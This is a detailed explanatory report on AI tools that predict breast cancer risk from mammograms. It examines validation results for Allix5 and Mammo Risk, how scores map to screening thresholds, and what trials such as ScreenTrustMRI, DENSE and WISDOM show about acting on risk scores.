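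Unlike the Gail model, Allix5 does not adjust for the chance that a woman dies of something else first. Suppose it gives an 80-year-old a five-year risk of 3%, and she has a 20% chance of dying from another cause during those five years. If the deaths are spread evenly, women like her will be alive and at risk for about 90% of the period on average, so about 2.7% will develop breast cancer. The difference is negligible for a healthy 45-year-old.

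### Does it matter if a high risk is overestimated?

The FDA argued that overestimating an already high risk may make little difference to a woman's care. Guidelines typically recommend extra screening or other measures above a five-year risk of 1.7% or 3%. If a woman's predicted risk is 8.65% and her real risk is 5.73%, both figures are well above those thresholds.

This reasoning works for a yes-or-no decision. Even if a woman with a score of 5% had a real risk a third lower, it would be about 3.3%, still above both thresholds. It works less well when the size of the risk matters. Gail gives the example of a 60-year-old who decides against tamoxifen, a preventive drug, because its risks outweigh its benefits for her. Suppose a drug prevents a third of breast cancers and causes serious side effects in 24 of every 1,000 women. It would prevent 29 cancers per 1,000 women if their risk were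 8.65%, more than the number of women it harms, but only 19 if their risk were 5.73%. The overestimate could also cause needless anxiety, which the FDA lists as a possible harm.

Like AI, traditional models can overestimate risk for high-risk women. Brantley and colleagues found this tendency in women with predictions above 3%.

Accuracy around the thresholds affects more women. RSNA reports that the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, use a threshold of 1.7% for image-based scores. Judging by the group averages, between 60% and 70% of the exams in Clairity's study scored above that. In the groups with average predictions between 1.4% and 2.4%, the predictions were off by at most 0.35 percentage points when current cancers were excluded. That error is small in absolute terms but large enough to put some women on the wrong side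 of the threshold.

### Results for different groups of women

Clairity repeated both tests for women of different races and ages, with and without dense breasts, and with and without implants. In the table, "yes" means that the errors in the percentages were shown to be within the tolerance.

| Group | Exams | AUC, all exams | AUC, no current cancers (95% interval) | Calibration shown, all exams | Calibration shown, no current cancers |
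|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34,743 | 0.73 | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) | Yes | Yes |
| Black | 28,931 | 0.67 | 0.63 (0.59–0.66) | Yes | No |
| Hispanic | 7,617 | 0.70 | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | Yes | No |
| Asian | 5,735 | 0.72 | 0.69 (0.63–0.77) | No | No |
| Under 50 | 20,156 | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.60–0.67) | No | No |
| 50 to 64 | 35,310 | 0.69 | 0.65 (0.63–0.68) | Yes | No |
| 65 and over | 22,045 | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.66) | No | No |
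| Dense breasts | 30,912 | 0.69 | 0.65 (0.62–0.67) | Yes | No |
| Non-dense breasts | 44,627 | 0.71 | 0.67 (0.65–0.69) | Yes | No |
| Implants | 1,738 | 0.73 | 0.63 (0.49–0.76) | No | No |

A "no" can mean that the percentages were wrong or that there was too little data to tell. For women with implants, the problem was clearly too little data, so the "no" doesn't show that Allix5 fails for them. Only 21 of their exams preceded a cancer, or about two for each of the ten risk groups. Demler and colleagues merge any group with fewer than five cases, because the GND test is unreliable with so few. The interval for the AUC was also very wide.

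The same explanation doesn't work for women of 65 and over, who had 749 exams followed by cancer. Their GND total for all exams was 46.8, close to the 48 expected if the errors in every group were exactly at the limit of tolerance. Predictions for women under 50 missed the standard only slightly when all exams were included. Without current cancers, the total for these younger women was 73, well above the 49 expected at the limit. The FDA's summary doesn't show whether the predictions in these age groups were mostly too high or too low. When current cancers are excluded, the overestimate in the top tenth probably explains much of the error.

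One of the FDA's arguments for Allix5 is that traditional models are less accurate for Black women. Allix5 met both goals in Black women when all exams were included, but its AUC was lower than in white women (0.67 against 0.73), and the confidence intervals don't overlap. When current cancers were excluded, the AUC in Black women fell to 0.63, below the goal of 0.64, and Clairity could not show that the risk percentages were accurate enough.

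One possible reason is the training data. Only about 6% of the training exams were recorded as coming from Black women, compared with 37% in the test. Race was unknown for another 30% of the training exams, so the real share may be higher. The FDA considers the training data more representative than the data behind traditional models. Its claim about those models is open to question, since Brantley and colleagues found no appreciable differences by race in the models' performance. They did find that the percentages became more accurate when they used separate cancer rates for each race.

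The FDA based its conclusions about these groups mainly on the results for all exams, even though it considers errors more harmful in women without a current cancer. In those women, Clairity showed acceptable calibration for only two of the thirteen groups it tested: white women and women examined on the Selenia Dimensions, the newer of the two Hologic models. The FDA suggests several reasons for the failures, including small numbers and the likelihood that some tests will fail by chance when many are run. Both are reasonable, but the evidence for the risk predicted for a Black woman or a 45-year-old is still weaker than the overall result suggests.

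The FDA says Clairity also analysed the results by clinic, but the summary doesn't include those figures, so readers can't check whether Allix5 did equally well at all five sites. The Atlanta hospital supplied 42% of the exams followed by cancer, so it strongly influenced the overall result.

### Would the same woman get the same score twice?

Taking a second set of mammograms to compare the scores would expose women to extra radiation, so Clairity simulated repeat exams. It first measured how images of the same woman differed between exams, such as in breast position and image brightness, using 1,046 patients in Colorado, Georgia and Washington, D.C. Clairity then applied ten randomly chosen changes of this kind to each of 102 other exams and scored the 1,020 altered versions.

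The intraclass correlation was 98%, which means that almost all the variation in scores came from differences between the women and very little from the changes to the images. The correlation is this high partly because the women's risks differ widely. If one woman's score varies between 1.5% and 2.1% and another's between 8% and 10%, it is easy to tell them apart, even though neither score is very precise.

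The coefficient of variation, which is more useful to an individual patient, shows how widely a woman's scores typically spread, relative to her average score. It averaged 17.5%. For a woman with an average score of 1.9%, that is a spread of about 0.33 percentage points. If her scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them would be below 1.7%, so whether her doctor suggests an MRI could depend on how she was positioned for the mammogram that day. The median change in score was 0.2 percentage points, but the mean was 0.8, so a few scores must have changed a great deal.

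A second test used real images. Technologists sometimes take more than one image of the same view, for example if the first misses part of the breast, and the software has to choose one. Clairity replaced the chosen image with another valid one from the same exam and recalculated the score, 600 times for each of the four standard views. The intraclass correlation was between 0.83 and 0.92, above the required 0.75, and the score changed by an average of 0.43 percentage points. Each comparison changed only one of the four images and kept the same woman, machine and day. Scores from mammograms a year apart could vary more, even if the woman's risk had not changed.

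## What studies show about risk prediction from 3D mammograms

A search in early December 2026 found no figures for Mammo Risk like those for Clairity. It found no AUC, no comparison of the software's risk percentages with actual cancer rates, and no results broken down by age, race or mammography machine.

Yesil describes a study of more than 65,000 mammograms, which would be enough to measure accuracy well. If 2% of those exams preceded a cancer, the study would include about 1,300 cancers, and the margin of error on an AUC of 0.70 would be less than 0.02 either way. But Yesil's phrase "strong predictive performance" could describe an AUC of 0.68 or 0.80. It is also unclear whether the study counted current cancers and how many years it followed the women.

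Until DeepHealth or the FDA releases results for Mammo Risk, the best evidence comes from other tools that predict risk from 3D mammograms. Their results show roughly how well this kind of prediction can work, though Mammo Risk could do better or worse.

### ProFound AI Risk

One of the first such tools was iCAD's ProFound AI Risk. RadNet bought iCAD in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for two mammography AI tools* describes ProFound Pro, the detection software in the same line, as a DeepHealth product. It is unclear whether DeepHealth built Mammo Risk from ProFound AI Risk or trained a new model.

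Version 1.0 of ProFound AI Risk, the older tool, estimates a woman's risk over one year, whereas Mammo Risk's shortest forecast covers three. ProFound combines demographic information with image features such as density, texture, calcium specks and differences between the breasts. It reports a percentage and one of four risk categories, and doesn't mark suspicious spots.

Mammo Risk's main validation was a 2022 study by Mikael Eriksson and colleagues in *Science Translational Medicine*. From about 154,000 American women screened with 3D mammograms, they selected 805 who developed cancer and 5,173 who did not. The model's one-year AUC was 0.82. The researchers developed and tested the model on women from the same screening population, so the result doesn't show how well it would work in other populations.

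In *Evaluating the Performance of Mammogram-Based AI Risk Model*, Ogunlade, Dakkak and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 96 women who had already had breast cancer, 32 of whom had another cancer within a year. Radiologists had read the women's 3D mammograms, which came from three Mayo Clinic centres, as normal or benign. The AUC was again 0.82, but with so few women the confidence interval was wide, from 0.73 to 0.92.

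At the cut-off the researchers chose, the tool flagged 81% of the women who developed cancer and 23% of those who did not. About 63% of the flagged women had cancer, but that share is high because the researchers selected a group in which a third of the women had cancer. If 100 of 10,000 women developed another cancer within a year, the same cut-off would flag about 81 of them and 2,320 others, so about 3% of flagged women would have cancer. Even 3% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on these same 96 women.

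MRI screening found half of the 32 cancers within a year of a normal mammogram, so many of the tumours were probably already present when the mammogram was taken. Treatment may also have influenced the result. Among women who stayed free of cancer, 73% had taken hormone-blocking treatment, compared with 44% of those who developed cancer. This treatment lowers the risk of another cancer and can change how the breast looks on a mammogram, so the tool may partly have identified the women who had taken it.

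### Why a one-year result does not establish five-year accuracy

A five-year AUC is roughly a weighted average of how well the tool ranks women diagnosed early and women diagnosed later. Suppose 200 of 10,000 women develop cancer within five years, 40 of them in the first year. A tool that is good at finding hidden tumours might have an AUC of 0.82 for those 40 but only 0.60 for the other 160. Its five-year AUC would then be about

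0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.64

If its AUC for the later cancers were 0.75, its five-year AUC would be 0.76. A one-year study can't distinguish between these two tools, because it includes none of the later cancers. A two-year study is only a little better, because it would still be missing around 120 of the 200 cancers.

The only five-year figure found for the ProFound risk model is 0.65, from the comparison by Arasu and colleagues. That is close to the lower result in the example, but the comparison didn't directly test the 3D tool because it used 2D images. It also included different women and only mammograms that radiologists had read as normal.

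Mirai also predicted five-year risk less accurately than one-year risk when researchers in Chicago tested it on 6,266 mammograms from 2,043 women. Its AUC was 0.71 for one year and 0.65 for five, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer*.

The percentages don't carry over either. Multiplying a one-year risk by five greatly overstates the five-year risk if many of the women have hidden tumours. For example, if 30 of 1,000 women have a hidden tumour that doctors find within a year, and 2 more women develop cancer in each of the five years, the group's one-year risk is 3.2% and its five-year risk is 4%. Multiplying the one-year risk by five would give 16%.

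### Five-year results from Boston

Dorster and colleagues tested their 3D model at Mass General Brigham on 21,599 exams, 498 of which preceded a cancer. They left out exams from the six months before a diagnosis, which removed many current cancers. The AUC was higher for longer periods:

| Cancer diagnosed within | Exams followed by cancer | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24 | 0.68 |
| 2 years | 178 | 0.72 |
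| 3 years | 299 | 0.75 |
| 4 years | 403 | 0.79 |
| 5 years | 498 | 0.80 |

Dorster and colleagues consider the first figure unreliable because it rests on only 24 exams. The rest of the pattern is still surprising, since cancers further in the future should be harder to predict.

One possible explanation is how the study handled incomplete follow-up. The five-year calculation includes a woman scanned in 2021 if she was diagnosed with cancer in 2023, but excludes her if she was still healthy. The most recent exams in the five-year comparison therefore all come from women with cancer.

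If the hospital updated its machines or their software over the years, newer images may look slightly different from older ones. A network could then get a good five-year AUC partly by recognising new images, and it could have learned to do this because the training data had the same gap. This wouldn't help a doctor, whose patients all have new images. The problem would grow with the length of the forecast, which fits the rising AUCs, but the study doesn't show that it happened. A simple check would be to compare women only with others scanned in the same year, but Dorster and colleagues don't report doing this.

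Age also helped. The women who developed cancer averaged 68.8 years old, and the healthy women averaged 65.1. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve, ranking the women by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.59.

The model seemed to perform worse in denser breasts. Its five-year AUC was 0.82 in women with scattered density, 0.78 in women with heterogeneously dense breasts and 0.72 in women with extremely dense breasts. The last group included only 16 women with cancer, so the decline may be due to chance. In Chicago, Mirai's AUC was also lower in dense breasts (0.58) than in non-dense breasts (0.72), but the difference was not statistically significant. These results are a reason to ask for data supporting Yesil's statement that Mammo Risk predicts well in dense breasts.

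The DBT-DINO study also kept recent exams only if a cancer followed, so its five-year AUCs of 0.78 for DBT-DINO and 0.76 for DINOv2 may both be too high. The difference between them was not significant, and this comparison is more reliable than either AUC because both encoders processed the same exams.

Researchers at Washington University published a long-term risk model for 3D mammograms in *Deriving a mammogram-based risk score from screening digital breast tomosynthesis* (2024), a year before Dorster and colleagues wrote that none existed. The Washington University team refined an existing model on 5,066 women, 105 of whom developed cancer, and then applied it to mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta.

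### 3D and 2D images of the same women

Dorster and colleagues suggest that 3D mammograms could predict cancer better than 2D ones, but they didn't test a 2D model on their patients. Researchers at NYU Langone tested both kinds of model in a study published in August 2026. They built a 3D model, NYU-DRP, from exams taken between 2016 and 2020. It uses a woman's current and earlier exams, her age and her breast density. The researchers compared it with a version limited to one 3D exam, and with Mirai on 2D images taken the same day. The test included about 34,600 exams.

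| Model | Images | Five-year AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | One 2D exam | 0.687 (0.668–0.705) |
| NYU model, single exam | One 3D exam | 0.706 (0.687–0.724) |
| NYU-DRP | Current and earlier 3D exams | 0.720 (0.703–0.738) |

The differences are statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. This is possible because all three models scored the same women, so a group that happened to be hard to rank would have lowered all three AUCs together.

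Using one 3D exam instead of one 2D exam added 0.019, or about 19 more correct rankings in every 1,000 pairs of women. The researchers think the extra depth detail may be responsible, according to AuntMinnie's *Longitudinal DBT could help improve long-term cancer risk prediction*. But the NYU team trained its model on patients from the hospitals where it was tested, while Mirai came from elsewhere, and this difference could also explain some of the gain. A fairer comparison would train two copies of one network on the same women, one with 2D images and the other with 3D.

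The advantage of 3D over 2D mammograms for predicting risk looks small so far, and part of it may not come from the images. The main benefit of a tool like Mammo Risk may be that it works in clinics that no longer take direct 2D mammograms.

Some women's risk in the study also didn't match their breast density. NYU Langone reports that the model rated 37.6% of women with extremely dense breasts as average risk, and 0.7% of these developed cancer within five years. It rated 15.5% of women with fatty breasts as high risk, and 2.5% of these developed cancer. These rates are based on only 5 cancers among 705 women and 10 among 404, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.7% in the first group and from 1.2% to 4.6% in the second. AuntMinnie gives slightly different percentages that lead to the same conclusion.

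### Why AUCs from different studies cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put the Boston model first with 0.80, NYU-DRP second with 0.72 and Allix5 third with 0.70. Mirai's results show why this would be a mistake. Its five-year AUC has varied considerably from one group of women to another:

| Women tested | Mirai's five-year AUC |
|---|---|
| Chicago, nearly half of the mammograms from Black women | 0.65 |
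| Women with normal mammograms, in the comparison by Arasu and colleagues | 0.67 |
| NYU Langone | 0.69 |
| 67,019 women in a study reported in May 2026 by Hall (2026) | 0.71 |

The range of 0.06 is three times the gap between 3D and 2D in the NYU study. DINOv2's results also varied between the first and second Boston studies, although both used patients from the same hospital group. When researchers summarised its features by their mean and standard deviation, its AUC was 0.79 in the first study and 0.76 in the second.

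Age is one reason for such differences. A high AUC is easier to reach in a study of women aged 40 to 80 than in one where everyone is about 60, because a tool can rank many pairs correctly just by giving older women higher scores. The NYU researchers also tested their model on 432 exams, half of them followed by cancer, from women matched by age and background. Its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68. A drop was expected, but this one could be due to chance because the smaller test has a wide margin of error. The Tyrer-Cuzick model, which relies partly on age, had an AUC of 0.57 in the matched group, compared with 0.61 in the study by Arasu and colleagues.

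The choice of which cancers to count matters as much. Removing current cancers lowered Allix5's AUC from 0.70 to 0.66. Dorster and colleagues removed cancers diagnosed within six months of the exam, and Arasu and colleagues started from normal mammograms, so neither result is exactly comparable to either of Allix5's.

The length of follow-up and the choice of healthy women for comparison can also change the result. The NYU exams all took place by August 2020 and the study ended in 2025, so even the women examined last could have had almost five years of follow-up. NYU's five-year AUC is therefore less likely to depend on the model recognising recent images, as the Boston one might. Choosing unusually healthy women can make prediction easier, while choosing women with suspicious but harmless findings can make it harder.

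Running several tools on the same women avoids most of these problems. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk* describes a newer model that had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.72 for invasive cancers in three groups of women, compared with 0.63 or 0.64 for Mirai in the same groups. This is good evidence that the newer model is better over ten years, a period Mirai was not built for. No such comparison was found for Mammo Risk. If DeepHealth reports an AUC of 0.73, for example, that alone won't show that its software is better than Allix5.

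### Other populations and other machines

A tool may be less accurate when used in a new country. One short-term risk model developed in Europe had an AUC of 0.73 in a European test but 0.68 in an American one. In the American test, its AUC was 0.67 for white women and 0.70 for Black women, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

A model can rank women by risk well and still give inaccurate percentages. Strand notes that in the study by Arasu and colleagues, Mirai gave 15% of women a five-year risk of at least 3%, but only about half as many cancers occurred as it predicted. The BCSC questionnaire model put 2.6% of women above that level, and 8% more cancers occurred than it predicted. A clinic that relied on Mirai's uncorrected percentages could have offered extra scans to many women whose real risk was below the clinic's threshold. The newer ten-year model's predicted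 totals were within about 1% of the number of cancers observed in both an American and a Swedish group.

Strand argues that researchers should test risk software separately in each population and on every type of machine it will be used with. Most have not done this for 3D mammograms. Ogunlade, Dorster and the NYU team used only Hologic machines, so their results provide little evidence of how well the software would work in a clinic with Siemens or GE machines. The NYU researchers plan to test their model on other makers' images next. As of DenseBreast-info's latest comparison, most risk software had been validated only on 2D mammograms.

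Even a study as large as the one Yesil describes may include too few cancers to show how accurate Mammo Risk is on every supported maker's machines. If one maker's machines produced 5% of the 65,000 mammograms and 2% of those preceded a cancer, the estimate for that maker would be based on only 65 cancers. An AUC of 0.70 would then have a confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.77, so the software could be much less accurate on those machines and the difference might not be detected.

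## What a high or low score can change, and whether acting on it helps

A search in early December 2026 found no trial in which doctors acted on Mammo Risk scores. But researchers have tested most of the steps a doctor might take after a high score. In late November 2026, a Swedish group reported the results of offering MRI scans to women whom an AI tool had rated high-risk.

### What a doctor can offer after a high score

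MRI finds more breast cancers than any other common scan. It uses a contrast agent, injected into a vein, that shows up strongly in most tumours because they have many leaky blood vessels. Dense tissue doesn't hide tumours on MRI the way it does on a mammogram. Ultrasound is cheaper and easier to get but finds fewer cancers. Contrast-enhanced mammography, an X-ray taken after an injection of iodine, performs more like MRI, but DenseBreast-info notes that the FDA has not yet approved it for screening.

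Another option is to have mammograms more often. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, recommends one every two years from age 40 to 74. A high score could be a reason to have one every year, though that would change nothing for a woman who already does.

Drugs such as tamoxifen make breast cancer less likely by blocking the effect of oestrogen, which many breast tumours need to grow. Women usually take them for five years. Tamoxifen can cause hot flushes and raises the risk of blood clots and, after menopause, womb cancer.

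Genetic counselling depends more on a woman's family history than on her score, but family history is an imperfect guide too. In *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues tested women for harmful variants in nine genes, and 30% of those who carried a high-risk variant had reported no family history of breast cancer.

### Two thresholds, 1.7% and 3%

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) added five-year risk to its screening guidelines in 2026. Women with a five-year risk of at least 1.7% can now "consider" an MRI, according to DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening*. The NCCN also keeps its older, firmer rule, which recommends MRI for women whose lifetime risk is at least 20 to 25%. A doctor can get the five-year figure from the Gail model or from image-based AI. According to RSNA, the new advice starts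 at age 35, and the MRI is in addition to a yearly mammogram. Neither description limits the advice to Clairity's tool, so a doctor could apply it to a Mammo Risk score.

Whether a report says to "recommend" or "consider" an MRI can decide who pays for it. According to DenseBreast-info, insurers typically cover a recommended MRI but may refuse one that the doctor is only asked to consider. Medicare and the health programmes for veterans and military families don't have to cover the MRI in either case.

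The Task Force counts a five-year risk of 3% as high and uses that threshold in its advice on who should be offered preventive drugs. Both this threshold and the 1.7% one come from research on those drugs. The 1.7% threshold is close to the Gail risk of 1.66% that many women needed to join a large tamoxifen trial in the 1990s. Neither threshold was based on the risk at which an MRI does more good than harm.

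A single threshold also treats women of different ages very differently. Five-year risk rises with age, and most women over about 58 pass 1.7% whatever their breasts look like. Lifetime risk falls with age, because fewer years remain in which to develop cancer. DenseBreast-info cites estimates by Colditz and colleagues of the five-year risk that corresponds to a 20% lifetime risk at each age:

| Age | 40–44 | 45–49 | 50–54 | 55–59 | 60–64 | 65–69 | 70–74 |
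|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year risk | 1.34% | 2.05% | 2.64% | 3.3% | 4.65% | 6.93% | 10.85% |

A 67-year-old with a five-year risk of 2.5% should consider an MRI under the 1.7% rule but doesn't qualify under the lifetime rule, while the reverse is true for a 42-year-old with a five-year risk of 1.5%. DenseBreast-info prefers a threshold of around 3% for women under 60 and a higher one after that, because 1.7% would send many older women for MRI based on age alone.

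However, the five-year rule has some merit, because an MRI finds cancers that exist now and the 67-year-old is more likely to have one. The younger woman has more years of life to gain if the scan finds a cancer. Choosing between them depends partly on values, so a more accurate score wouldn't settle the question.

The American College of Physicians is more cautious about extra scans. It recommends against giving average-risk women MRI or ultrasound solely because they have dense breasts, and suggests considering 3D mammography instead, as BIDMC's *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women* reports. A woman with dense breasts and a score of 1.8% could therefore get different advice from two doctors who each follow a respected guideline.

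### What the thresholds would mean for 1,000 women

The Allix5 results on Innolitics, with current cancers left out, give a rough idea of how many women each threshold would affect. The example below assumes 1,000 women with the same spread of scores and cancer rates. It counts every woman in a tenth of the group as above a threshold if that tenth's average prediction is above it. The counts are approximate, and Allix5 is another company's product that reads 2D images, so Mammo Risk may give quite different numbers.

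| Threshold | Women flagged | Flagged, cancer within five years | Flagged, no cancer within five years | Cancers among the other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 600 | 21 | 579 | 5 |
| 3% | 300 | 14 | 286 | 12 |

With a threshold of 3%, doctors would flag just over half of the women who go on to develop cancer. Of the roughly 300 women flagged, about one in 21 would develop it and 286 would not. Lowering the threshold to 1.7% would identify 7 more women who develop cancer but flag 300 more women, and more than half of the women screened would then count as high-risk.

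If flagged women have an MRI every year, 300 women would have about 1,500 scans over five years. Those scans could find at most 14 cancers, or about 9 per 1,000 scans. For 600 women, 3,000 scans could find at most 21 cancers, or 7 per 1,000. Mammograms would have found some of those cancers early enough anyway.

### What a low score does not rule out

In the same example, 12 of the 700 women below the 3% threshold would develop cancer within five years. Even among the 400 with the lowest scores, about 5 would. A woman who stopped getting mammograms because she took a low score to mean no risk would lose a test known to prevent deaths.

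A falsely low score can also harm a woman who keeps getting mammograms. If she has dense breasts and several relatives who have had breast cancer, her doctor might have ordered an MRI, but after seeing a score of 0.9%, they might both decide she doesn't need one. The doctor should still act on a strong family history, and a new lump needs checking whatever the score.

Under the NCCN advice, as RSNA and DenseBreast-info describe it, a high score is a reason to add an MRI, but a low score isn't a reason to have fewer mammograms. Some trial evidence supports screening low-risk women less, but it is based on a different way of estimating risk.

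### ScreenTrustMRI: MRI for women chosen by AI

In September 2026, CURE (2026), a magazine for people with cancer, reported that researchers were still studying whether extra scans based on AI risk scores improve outcomes. The best evidence so far came two months later from the ScreenTrustMRI trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm.

The researchers ran AISmartDensity on normal mammograms from 59,810 women. The tool put 4,555 of the women (7.6%) in its high-risk group, according to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. Of these, 1,315 agreed to take part. A computer assigned about half to a single MRI scan and the rest to ordinary screening, which in Sweden is a mammogram every two years.

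*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported how many cancers the scans found. The new results cover the next 27 months, long enough to include the next regular mammogram. The researchers counted a cancer as found late if it appeared between screenings, was an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm, or had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI had a cancer found late, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 with it.

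That is a large effect, and because the women were randomly assigned to MRI, differences between them are unlikely to explain it. But the rates correspond to only about 17 women in one group and 3 in the other. A rough calculation from those counts puts the true reduction between about 40% and 95%.

The figure of 4.8 also seems to leave out the cancers found by the trial's MRI scans. A quarter of those tumours measured 17 mm or more, so including them would have given a higher rate. Leaving them out is defensible, since the MRI probably found them well before the next mammogram would have, but it means the result doesn't count all the large tumours in each group.

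The effect on a whole population would be smaller. Gudmundsson reports just under 3 late cancers per 1,000 women whom the tool rated low-risk. If that group includes everyone below the cut-off, about 160 late cancers would occur among its roughly 55,000 women. About 120 would occur among the 4,555 women with high scores if none of them had an MRI. Giving every high-risk woman an MRI would then prevent about a third of all late cancers. Only a third of the women invited in the trial accepted, and at that rate MRI would prevent about an eighth of all late cancers.

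The trial is encouraging but only indirect evidence for Mammo Risk, because AISmartDensity was built to pick women for an MRI straight after a normal mammogram. A tool that predicts cancer over three to five years may pick women with fewer hidden tumours, in which case a single MRI would find fewer cancers. The trial also used 2D images from Hologic machines, and AISmartDensity flagged fewer than 8% of women, far fewer than a 1.7% risk threshold would. Many American women have a mammogram every year, which leaves less time for a missed cancer to grow before the next one.

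American researchers are running similar studies with Mirai. Targeted Oncology (2026) describes one, called MIRAI-MRI, that will measure the benefit of using AI scores to decide who has an MRI. According to the National Cancer Institute, another study, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), will measure how many cancers MRI finds in women the AI rates as high-risk. The UCSF study should show whether MRI finds as many cancers in American women as it did in Stockholm, but a detection rate can't show whether those women live longer.

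### DENSE and BRAID: extra scans for dense breasts

Before AI scores, breast density was the usual basis for choosing women for extra scans. The Dutch DENSE trial included 40,373 women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram. The researchers offered 8,061 of them an MRI, and the rest continued with ordinary screening. The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer that appears between a normal screening and the next one.

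According to *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening*, 2.5 per 1,000 women in the invited group had an interval cancer during the two years between screenings, compared with 5.0 per 1,000 in the other group. Many of the invited women never had the scan. Among those who did, the rate was about 0.8 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for similar women who had not been invited.

The first round of MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, and the second, two years later, found 5.8. A first scan picks up tumours that have built up over several years, while a later scan finds mostly those that have become visible since. The 64 per 1,000 in ScreenTrustMRI also came from a first scan, so repeat scans every year or two should find far fewer cancers.

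Hall reports that MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 in DENSE, probably because AISmartDensity found a group with many more hidden tumours. It flagged 12% of the women with extremely dense breasts, but also 11% of those in the next category down, whom the DENSE researchers would not have invited. The women were from different countries and the trials were years apart, so the comparison isn't exact.

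In the British BRAID trial, Fiona Gilbert's team at the University of Cambridge tested which extra scan works best for women with dense breasts and normal mammograms. They randomly assigned more than 9,000 of these women to a short MRI, contrast-enhanced mammography, automated ultrasound or no extra scan. *Acceptance, experience, and feedback for supplemental screening in dense breasts* reports that in an earlier Cambridge screening group, mammograms found only about 60% of cancers in heterogeneously dense breasts and 51% in extremely dense ones.

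The short MRI found about 17 cancers per 1,000 scans, contrast-enhanced mammography about 19 and ultrasound about 4. For invasive cancers alone, MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography each found three times as many as ultrasound, and the tumours were half the size, AuntMinnie reports. A woman with a high score who is offered an ultrasound because the clinic has no MRI slot available is therefore getting a test that finds far fewer cancers. These results don't show whether finding the cancers prevented later disease.

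Neither trial used an AI score, so they tested scans, not Mammo Risk. They suggest MRI could help women Mammo Risk flags if those women have as many hidden tumours as the women in the trials, but nobody has shown that they do.

### WISDOM: more screening for some women and less for others

WISDOM is the largest American trial of screening by risk. Esserman and colleagues recruited women aged 40 to 74 from all 50 states and randomly assigned 28,372 of them either to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on their own risk. They estimated risk from the BCSC questionnaire model together with tests for the nine genes and for many common variants that each have a small effect. They then divided the women in the risk-based group as follows:

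| Risk group | Who was in it | Share of women | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Five-year risk of 6% or more, or a high-risk gene variant | 2% | Every six months, alternating mammogram and MRI |
| Elevated | Risk in the top 2.5% for their age | 8% | Mammogram every year |
| Average | Most other women | 63% | Mammogram every two years |
| Lowest | Aged 40 to 49 with a five-year risk below 1.3% | 27% | None until age 50 or a risk of 1.3% |

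More than 2.5% of the women were in the elevated group, perhaps because women with a family history of breast cancer were more eager to join. Women in the top two groups also received advice about lowering their risk.

Screening most women less did not lead to more cancers at stage IIB or later, the main safety measure. By that stage, a tumour is large or has usually spread to nearby lymph nodes. Over a median of about five years, 21 women in the risk-based group had such a cancer, compared with 31 in the annual group. The difference could be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that risk-based screening increases these cancers by more than about 10%.

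The researchers also hoped the risk-based group would have fewer biopsies, but it had slightly more (1,029 against 943), a difference that could be due to chance. The group had 8% fewer mammograms and about 50% more MRI scans.

The two groups in the trial did not end up with very different screening. Women in the annual group had on average 0.47 recorded mammograms a year, or about one every two years, compared with 0.43 in the risk-based group. Many women whom the researchers had told to wait had a mammogram anyway. Groups with similar care tend to have similar results, even if one plan would be worse for women who followed it exactly. The results therefore don't justify the claim by Laura Esserman, who led the trial, that its findings "should transform clinical guidelines for breast cancer screening" (UCSF, 2025).

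The rate of invasive cancer rose steadily from the lowest risk group to the highest, so the estimates sorted women by risk. No woman in the highest group had a stage IIB or later cancer, but the group had only 291 women, so that could easily be luck. Use of preventive drugs in that group doubled, but only from 5% to 10%. Evidently, most women who learn that their risk is high decide against the drugs or are never prescribed them.

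WISDOM didn't use AI to read mammograms. Its method can estimate a woman's risk before her first mammogram, which Mammo Risk can't do, and it includes genes that Mammo Risk doesn't test. The trial therefore can't show that it is safe to skip mammograms because of a low Mammo Risk score. A European trial of risk-based screening, MyPeBS, is due to report in 2027.

### The harms of acting on a score

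More scans mean more false alarms. In ScreenTrustMRI, radiologists found something that needed checking in 95 of the 559 women who had an MRI. Doctors took biopsies from 71 of them, and 36 had cancer. Per 1,000 women scanned, that is 64 with cancer, 63 whose biopsies found no cancer, and 43 who needed checking but had no biopsy. Most of this last group had repeat scans over the next two years. The DENSE figures imply that about 95 of every 1,000 women had to come back after their first MRI and that 78 of them did not have cancer.

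False alarms should become less common after the first MRI, because radiologists can then compare new scans with earlier ones. But a woman who has an MRI every year for five years has five chances of a false alarm. The score can also cause worry. In the example with 1,000 women, with a 3% threshold, 286 women would be told they are at high risk but would not have breast cancer in the next five years.

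Overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have caused trouble, is harder to measure. The woman has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy or drugs, that she doesn't need. Doctors can't tell which cancers these are. In DENSE, MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 4 interval cancers. Some of the other 12 or so would have turned up at the next mammogram, some years later, and some never.

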